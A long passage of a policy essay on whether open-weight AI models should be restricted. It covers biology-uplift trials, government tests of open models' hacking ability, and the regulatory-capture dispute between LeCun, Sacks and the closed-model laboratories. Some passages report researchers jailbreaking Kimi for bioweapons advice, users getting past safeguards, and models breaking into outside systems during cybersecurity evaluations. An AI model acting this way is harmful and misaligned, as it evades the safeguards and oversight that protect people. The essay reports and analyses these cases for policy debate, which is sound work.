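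So few people finished that the main result is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). A large effect on novices is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

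Whether a moderate effect would justify regulation depends on numbers that the trial could not measure. If attackers had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. Hong and colleagues' best estimate for the core sequence, a 1.32-fold increase, would add 320 deaths a year. The starting chance and death toll are invented, and the real chance could be a hundred times higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a helpful chatbot might encourage more people to try.

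The choice of models also limits the result. Participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving in the last weeks. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off. The trial therefore roughly shows how much an open model with the same abilities would help, though a determined user of open weights could also train the model to stop refusing and add specialised knowledge. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case.

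Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with similar models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had taken four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. The study had only 57 participants, some of whom had experience testing language models.

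The two results are compatible if AI supplies knowledge much more readily than manual skill. On that reading, the substitution argument had failed by mid-2025, because people with AI could solve problems that a search engine did not help them solve. The blocker argument still held for novices in a laboratory. People who have laboratory training and lack only the knowledge might gain more from AI, but neither study tested them.

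Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This strengthens the case that AI adds danger beyond that of the internet. But it weakens the case that open models are more dangerous than closed ones, at least with the safeguards of mid-2025, because the argument for restricting open weights depends on closed models' safeguards working.

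### Company classifications and tests of open models

Developers have treated some models as more dangerous than the laboratory trial alone would suggest. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons in Anthropic's own trials, which contributed to the company's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Hong and colleagues' participants used the same model. The two findings are compatible because planning on paper is easier than laboratory work. A company that can't rule out a catastrophe may also reasonably take precautions before it has proof. But Anthropic's classification was a precaution, and legislators shouldn't treat it as a measurement of how many more people could make a weapon.

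The classification matters for open models because the safeguards it calls for, such as monitoring and filters, stop working once a model's weights are published. MIRI had concluded in 2024 that a company following Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety policies could not publish its most powerful models.

Before OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a version of it to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. That version was still less capable than the company's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk, and it added little to what existing open models could do. The test addresses the Harrises' worry about what others might do to a model after its release, but it covers only the techniques OpenAI tried, and the company was judging its own product. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling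 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) criticizes evaluators across the field for often disclosing little about how they ran their tests.

Governments have begun to test open models too. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported tests by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI. They used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model that knows of a software flaw can develop a working attack on it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 therefore added no hacking ability beyond what the best closed models already had. But attackers whom closed services would refuse or ban have to choose among open models, so for them K3 is better compared with the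 best open model before it.

Moonshot, K3's developer, has since adopted a marginal-risk test. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said that it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It had removed data about cyberattacks and defence from the training material to reduce the model's hacking ability, while keeping general coding skills. This is a notable concession from an open developer, but the limit is loose. If the frontier includes closed models, the limit would allow Moonshot to publish a model that hacks as well as the best of them, without any of their safeguards.

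Removing the data is probably more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because it leaves less hidden ability for an attacker to unlock. A revised version of the second biology study reported that extra training on virology papers had taught Llama 2 nothing. 1a3orn observed in 2023 that, if so, developers could safely publish models that had never learned virology. MIRI expected instead that further training could restore a missing ability at a fraction of the original cost. Both might be right for different models, and an outside test of K3.1 Pro after such training would be more informative than Moonshot's description of its data.

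Biological safeguards on open models remain weak. In September 2026 researchers got past the safety limits of Moonshot's Kimi and obtained advice on biological weapons, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). As in 2023, this doesn't show that the advice is better than what an attacker could find elsewhere.

### The claims of 2023 and 2024 after three years

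1a3orn's criticism of the early studies still holds, but it no longer describes the field, which now has controlled trials. NTIA's statement that no model gave more help than the internet is also out of date, at least for problems that people can solve at a computer. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little to automated hacking, provided defenders kept better tools than attackers. That finding is out of date too. By 2026 governments were testing whether models could develop complete attacks, and a leading open developer was deliberately weakening its model.

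Predictions of danger have a mixed record. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that if developers took no precautions, there was a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing steps of a biological attack within two or three years. In Hong and colleagues' trial two years later, most novices with AI still could not complete the core tasks. Amodei's prediction was closer for knowledge than for laboratory work, and it was not limited to novices. MIRI underestimated how quickly open models would advance. It guessed that models like the closed ones of early 2024 would be openly available by early 2026, but Meta published what it called a frontier-level model within four months.

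*Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. That is mostly right. Large biological attacks were very rare before chatbots, so a few years without one would be likely even if open models had doubled the risk. The lack of attacks does count against the most alarming claims, such as that Llama 2 had already given many ordinary people the ability to cause a pandemic.

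Testing has also been too slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session. By then open models trailed closed ones by months rather than years, so most of NTIA's lead time had passed before anyone could read the findings. Neither their trial nor Zhang and colleagues' compared people using an open model with its refusals removed to people using a closed model with its safeguards on. That comparison would measure the difference between publishing a model and selling access to it, which the case for a weights permit depends on.

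## The charge of regulatory capture

Safety advocates had little evidence in 2023 and 2024 that published weights made a catastrophe more likely, and some critics attributed the continued demand for restrictions to commercial interest. Companies that sell access to closed models lose customers when someone gives a comparable model away, and a law against publishing weights would remove that competition. These critics accused the leading companies of exaggerating the danger to obtain such a law, and called this regulatory capture.

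### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler formalised the idea of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, quotes his claim that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states. It never approved a new major long-distance airline in 40 years, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News. A permit regime for AI is more open to this comparison than most rules are, because it would also let an agency decide who may enter a market.

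Scholars now use the term more widely. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad rules that officials came up with on their own and good rules that companies lobbied for. The definition also covers weak or absent regulation, so a company that persuades Congress not to regulate a dangerous product has captured policy.

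Ordinary lobbying is not enough to show regulatory capture. Companies know things about their models that officials don't, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable.

A rule that favours large firms isn't necessarily a sign of regulatory capture, because nearly any rule with a fixed cost burdens small firms more, whoever asked for it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, points out that restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than a single sandwich shop. The public is still better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

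Sincere advocates and self-interested firms may want the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because they made more money when legal shops had to close. Whether an alliance like this amounts to capture depends on whose influence got the law passed and whether the public was worse off.

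In the Washington Examiner column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Timothy Carney (2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word for AI. He objects that the companies shape the rules from the beginning instead of taking over a regulator later. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture covers both cases.

Applied to open weights, the charge has four premises:

1. Companies that sell closed models would gain from a restriction.
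2. They sought it.
3. Officials adopted it because of the companies' influence.
4. The public would lose by it.

The charge of regulatory capture doesn't depend on the companies' motives. A law their executives obtain could help or harm the public whether or not those executives honestly fear bioweapons. People who make the charge often add that the companies don't believe their own warnings, but that is a separate claim and much harder to prove.

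### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, just before the Gladstone and CAIP plans appeared. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank employees, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Most also didn't think American AI policy at the time reflected capture.

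Only three interviewees talked about companies using regulation against competitors. One said that developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers yet because they had not succeeded in commercialising their products. That is out of date, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to Kahn. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is a reasonable point about start-ups that want to train their own models, but not about companies that use open weights. Once a developer has paid for the training and published the weights, thousands of companies that could never have afforded the run can offer a competing service, and a publication ban would prevent this.

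A former congressional staffer came closer to the critics' suspicion, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some accusers, particularly companies whose accusations seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include Yann LeCun, Andreessen Horowitz and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. They warned that it can be premature to declare a policy captured while debate over it continues. Their sample was small and not random, so it shows what some well-placed people worried about in early 2024, not how common each kind of influence was.

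*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and political contributions to ignoring existing laws, sponsoring research and hyping technology. The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. They chose 25 of the articles because they dealt with capture, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. The choice of articles made a large difference to the results, as lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles chosen for dealing with capture and 3% of the Reuters sample.

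Even so, Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters stories. The rate is high partly because the labels are broad. They cover a government repeating an industry's arguments and a company misinterpreting a privacy law. The labels describe tactics, and most don't require that a policy changed or that the public lost anything, so the 249 instances can't all be counted as capture in Wei and colleagues' sense. Applying the labels also takes much judgment. Two researchers coded each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what it causes.

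Their list of arguments that companies and officials use to justify capture is more relevant to open weights. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape came next with 15, and appeals to the national interest, such as winning the AI race, were also common. Opponents of permits use all three. None of the 11 arguments on the list is a warning about catastrophe, the tactic that LeCun and the White House adviser David Sacks attributed to the closed-model companies. An argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct, and regulation does sometimes stifle innovation.

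### LeCun and Sacks against the closed-model companies

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the accusation on October 29, 2023, the day before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. He wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and trying "to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*.

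LeCun treated scientists who warned of catastrophe differently from the three executives. DailyAI quotes him telling one of them that they, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun. He thought the scientists' fears were preposterous but apparently sincere. In Yandle's terms, the scientists were the Baptists and the executives were the bootleggers.

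LeCun could point to at least one request for licensing. In May 2023 Altman had asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back open-source projects and smaller companies. His testimony supports the claim that a closed-model company sought licensing, but not the claim that it sought a ban on open research.

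Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said on October 14, 2025, that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

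*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic had been the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53, a new California law. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had supported that exemption and proposed an early version of it. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

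The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic was using SB 53 against start-ups, because a company trying to burden small rivals with paperwork wouldn't ask legislators to exempt them. It is less reassuring for open models in general, because Anthropic's closest open competitors often come from companies as large as Meta. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to get permission to publish weights, and an open developer can publish a safety protocol as easily as a closed one, so the law did not eliminate Anthropic's open competitors.

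Reid Hoffman, an investor, defended Anthropic, calling it "one of the good guys". His firm, Greylock, had invested in the company, so his support is weak evidence of its motives.

LeCun repeated his accusation in November 2025. Anthropic had reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out a large cyberattack with little human help. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation. LeCun told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", and said Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack.

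Several security specialists also complained that the report did not identify the hacking tools or give the technical traces others would need to check the story and look for the same attackers. This criticism supports the word "dubious" but is not evidence about the motive. If Anthropic wanted to turn a senator against open weights, the incident was an odd one to publicise, since the attackers had used its own closed model. Murphy could just as well have concluded that closed models' safeguards don't work. Anthropic could answer that it caught the attackers only because it could see how they were using Claude, and that it could not have seen this if they had been running downloaded weights.

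### OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026

By the summer of 2026, the two leading American closed-model companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The article notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open weights.

The companies' positions differed more than the headline suggests. Amodei stressed that developers lose control over weights once they release them. OpenAI, which had published an open-weight model, warned about distillation. A spokesperson said OpenAI saw open source as part of "democratizing access" but wanted it to fit within a national framework. The company did not explain how that would work. The spokesperson also said China's progress was "not an argument against openness".

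Some advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to de facto restrictions on independently developed models. Such restrictions seem most likely if officials act on suspicion, because it is hard to prove what a developer trained a model on.

The release of Kimi K3 in mid-July brought a more direct accusation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the administration would eventually decide that its "best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around the use of Chinese models, which would lead companies to avoid them without a formal ban. Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which would benefit his employer. Ball replied that he was not recommending an "ill-justified" campaign of discouragement, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

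The most serious allegation that month was secondhand. *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, said Axios had reported that officials were considering a ban on K3 and other Chinese models at the request of American frontier laboratories. If that is accurate, some laboratories privately requested restrictions that they later opposed publicly. OpenAI and Google signed the industry's open letter against restrictions within days, and Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. One sentence in a newsletter is not enough evidence to conclude that any of them lied.

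The three executives whom LeCun had accused in 2023 published plans for regulating the most advanced models within about five weeks of each other. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them. Amodei proposed a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, with reviews that would start out voluntary but could become compulsory. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

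### The charge against Gladstone and CAIP

A ban or permit regime for open weights would have removed some of the closed-model companies' competitors, but the two plans of 2024 would also have imposed heavy burdens on those companies. Gladstone's illustrative upper limit on compute was close to what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so it might have stopped OpenAI and Google from training anything much larger. CAIP's bill would have required them to get a permit for each of their best models. Whether the companies would have benefited overall depends on how much they feared open models in 2024, when closed models were still well ahead.

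The evidence that the leading AI companies sought either plan is very weak. No published account of either plan shows OpenAI, Google or Anthropic asking for it. The State Department paid for Gladstone's report, and although Harris and his co-authors spoke with contacts at the leading AI companies, they also criticised those companies' security. CAIP's case for its bill rested partly on distrust of private companies' incentives. Critics have also looked for a connection through CAIP's donors, but a grant from someone with shares in an AI company would not show that the company influenced the bill.

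Congress adopted neither plan, so there is no official decision that anyone could have captured. Critics could at most prove an attempt at capture, and they would need evidence of the companies' involvement to do so.

The critics have a better argument about what might have happened after a law passed. CAIP's draft included conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's senior staff, which offered some protection against capture, but the agency would also have relied on private technical evaluators. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that such evaluators attend the same events as the companies they assess and may not be independent of them. The agency could also have set the passing score for each permit. A company could therefore have captured the process by influencing the evaluators or the scoring, even if it had no part in writing the bill.

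How much the public would lose from a ban depends on how dangerous published weights are and how much people gain from having them. Someone who thinks a released model could kill millions of people will accept the end of open competition near the frontier to prevent that, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see a loss with no benefit. The charge of capture therefore can't replace the argument about marginal risk, because anyone who accepts its last premise, that the public loses, has already taken a side in that argument.

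### The charge against the laboratories

The case against the laboratories is stronger on the question of who would benefit from a ban. Kimi K3 cost roughly 40% less than the American models it beat on some coding tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Amodei conceded that banning Chinese open models "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition", but said this had never been his goal (Quartz, 2026).

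The laboratories also lobby heavily. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. The total doesn't show what the companies asked for, and their known requests vary. Anthropic complained to the Senate that the Chinese company Alibaba had distilled its models on a huge scale. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for capable models, both open and closed, with exemptions for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. Masnick replied that Anthropic, though it opposed a ban on open models, wanted to ban everything that makes them good.

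Masnick's criticism would be fair if the test assumed that someone will remove an open model's safeguards, and failed any model that is dangerous without them. No such model could pass, so the test would in effect ban publishing its weights. A ban might be right for a model that could help to start a pandemic, but it would leave the market for such models to closed companies. A test for only extreme dangers would let most open models through. According to Kahn, Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Exemptions for small companies and weaker models fit that description, but they don't help a developer who publishes a model as good as Anthropic's.

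The laboratories have not consistently sought the strictest rules possible. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill before giving it qualified support. In 2026 the two companies backed different bills in Massachusetts. Anthropic's required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply, while OpenAI's had neither provision. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Their interviewees more often feared that companies would use their influence to weaken the rules, and for OpenAI, at least, that fear fits the record better than LeCun's.

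Anthropic is the better candidate for the charge, but its warnings have also hurt it. The export controls of June 2026 led it to shut down its Mythos and Fable models. A Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) found that five in every 1,000 words Anthropic published that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Critics said that the company had helped to bring the restrictions on itself. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was sincere, since a cynical strategy can backfire, but a regulator under its control would hardly have taken its best products off the market.

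The third premise fails for publishing weights, because the federal government had not restricted it by December 2026. Anthropic did get some of the tighter chip controls it wanted when the administration restricted remote access in November. But many people in Washington with no stake in Anthropic also wanted such controls, so it is hard to tell how much the company's lobbying mattered.

### The accusers' own interests

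LeCun worked for the American company that gained most from freedom to publish. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that Meta might want its models to become a kind of operating system for AI, like Google's Android for phones, so it could make money from services built on them. The article also gave a good reason to think LeCun was sincere. He was one of the most respected researchers in the field, could have worked almost anywhere, and may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* added that he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta when he renewed his accusation in November 2025.

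A strict permit regime would have reduced the value of Andreessen Horowitz's investments in open models, much as free models take business from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Birhane and colleagues, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both helped fund a political group that promotes industry-friendly AI policy. The investors and the laboratories were therefore sometimes on the same side.

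The same four premises can be used to test the charge against supporters of open weights. One of the clearest examples in Wei and colleagues' paper involves Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, joined the company's founders and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some of the Act's requirements. Mistral stood to gain from the exemption and sought it through someone who had recently been in government. Whether the exemption would have harmed the public depends, again, on how dangerous Mistral's models were.

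The planned exemption of American open models from federal testing fits the pattern of regulatory capture about as well as chip controls do. Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz stood to gain from the exemption and had just asked the government not to restrict such models, but their influence on the decision is as hard to establish as Anthropic's on chip controls.

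## The argument from concentrated power and competition with China

Two objections to restricting weights do not depend on whether safety advocates and AI companies are sincere. One is that a restriction leaves powerful AI with a few firms and governments, which is dangerous in itself. The other is that an American ban would push developers towards foreign models without removing those models from the internet. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "good intentions are not a governance system", while accepting that many leaders of the frontier laboratories are thoughtful people facing hard problems.

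### Howard's essay

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made the argument about concentrated power eight months before Gladstone's plan appeared. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them.

Howard points out that these models are general-purpose tools, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that they will never help someone do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee therefore has to let the public use the model only through a restricted service. But the staff of the company running the service still have full access to the model. They can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else should grow.

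He thought society could live with licensing if progress in AI stalls, since at worst it would be unnecessary and would hand a few companies a valuable market. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would put it in the hands of a few organisations, and the board that decides who may join them could become the most powerful body in the world. On this argument, taking the safety advocates' forecasts more seriously strengthens the case against the licensing they propose.

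Howard also thought the licensed companies would fail to keep their models to themselves. Weights are easy to copy, and people who wanted them badly enough would use bribery, blackmail or theft, or spend about $100 million training their own models. This is in tension with his argument about concentrated power, because a model that leaked to everyone would no longer concentrate power. He could reply that a partial leak is the worst outcome, since criminals and rival governments would have the model and law-abiding people would not.

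He wanted laws about how AI is used instead of licences. People who do harm with a model would be liable for it, companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and laboratories would secure equipment such as DNA printers. He thought securing the printers would be a big job, but much smaller than restricting the world's computers.

Two of Howard's supporting claims have become harder to defend. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, as Axios reported. Howard could count a test as a use, but then a law on use would have to cover tests inside the laboratory. He also argued that there was time to wait, citing a forecast that gave transformative general AI less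 than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Three years later, Mark Zuckerberg, who agreed with him about openness, expected people to be using superintelligence within a few years.

### Zuckerberg and LeCun

In July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. But a year later he warned that superintelligence would bring new risks. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less.

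Zuckerberg returned to the theme in a Wall Street Journal article on July 28, 2026, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, and expanded on it in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls a balance of power the foundation of safety. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he says one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, while a society equipped with them would repair its systems. He also rejects the hope of a single benevolent AI, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some values over others.

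According to Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called for a pause on advanced AI. He also worried about people losing power, but he expected them to lose it to machines, regardless of how many companies owned the machines.

Zuckerberg's essay is also weaker support for open weights than it first appears. Most of the distribution he describes would happen through Meta's own service, which would offer a free version to billions of people and auction more computing to those who want to pay for it. Meta planned to resume publishing some models' weights, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). But a free service leaves the weights with Meta, the arrangement Howard warned against, and a publication ban would not stop Meta from offering that service.

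LeCun makes a version of the argument that does not depend on superintelligence. Speaking at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026, after he had left Meta, he said that people increasingly get information through AI assistants and that every assistant is biased (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). If a handful of American and Chinese companies make all the assistants, he expects democracy, minority languages and local cultures to suffer. He wants many assistants for the same reason that a country needs many newspapers, and thinks most countries can get them only by adapting an open model. He called the dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century.

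Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, makes a related complaint about "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot inspect, adapt or control. Unlike LeCun's worry about bias, this complaint applies even when many companies compete, if all of them keep their weights private.

### What each side assumes about attack and defence

Supporters of restrictions have the opposite fear, that once enough people have a dangerous capability, nobody can deter them all. A government can threaten a rival state or prosecute a company because it knows where to find them, but it usually doesn't know who has downloaded a model's weights.

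Suppose ten organisations have a model that could start a pandemic, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one this year. The chance that at least one does is about 1%. If a million people have the model instead, and each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a pandemic, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, even though each person is a thousand times less dangerous than each organisation. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out anything the other holders might do to prevent the attack or limit the damage, which Howard and Zuckerberg are counting on.

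Zuckerberg explicitly assumes that police, armies and other defenders have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more out of the same model, and that in some cases they will have better models too. Access would therefore not be equal, and he even proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can start repairing critical systems early. A rule that kept the most dangerous models private for a few months while defenders prepared would serve the same purpose, though Zuckerberg does not want to delay public access by much.

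For software, there is evidence on both sides. A programmer who finds a flaw can send the fix to every user, and Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, describes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Although the defenders had found the flaws first, their published fixes showed the attacker where to look, and extra computing power would not have protected someone whose browser had yet to update.

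Zuckerberg's argument is harder to apply to biology. In July he treated it separately, saying that governments and other institutions should coordinate on responsible deployment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In August he added that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. That suggests the starting risk is low, but it doesn't show that defenders would win. Vaccines need trials and factories, which a million people with capable models would not speed up much. The companies' safeguards matter more here, and open models often have few. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety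 group SaferAI set.

People who would rather have only a few holders of powerful models also assume that those few will behave well and guard the weights. Gladstone's own plan reported that many laboratory employees doubted their laboratories' security. Governments can deter one another, but citizens have few ways to deter a government that has the only powerful model.

### How close the foreign models are

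The objection about foreign models depends mostly on measurable facts. A month before Kimi K3 appeared, Lambert and Xu (2026) wrote in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that American start-ups in coding, law and other fields were already building on Chinese open models because they could not afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices. They argued that if the United States restricted open models because of China, it would discourage American work on them and push the rest of the world to adopt Chinese ones. They wanted more support for open models in the United States, but accepted that open models nearing the frontier deserve monitoring.

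Kimi K3 made this case much easier to argue. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow China's gap with the United States to weeks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models on a general index of ability. The lag for each major open release was the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

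| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | United States | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so by December 3 K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was about six months behind. Open models were roughly as close to the frontier in July 2024 as in November 2026, but in 2024 the closest open model was American, so a federal rule could have applied to it. The objection was therefore weaker when Gladstone and CAIP published their plans than it is now.

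Other measurements put open models further behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the private results may be more reliable.

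For a safety rule, hacking ability matters more than a general score. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The network had no defenders. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April.

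CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest American models. By October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open model, and Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months.

### From the same facts to limits on Chinese models

If an American publication ban would fail because foreign weights remain available, a government can drop the idea or try to restrict foreign models too. Lambert and Xu favoured publishing weights in the United States. Amodei favoured controls on chips and distillation, which are meant to weaken this objection to a ban by making it harder for Chinese developers to stay close to American ones. Members of Congress who wanted Chinese models out of government systems also worried that American companies would come to depend on a rival's technology.

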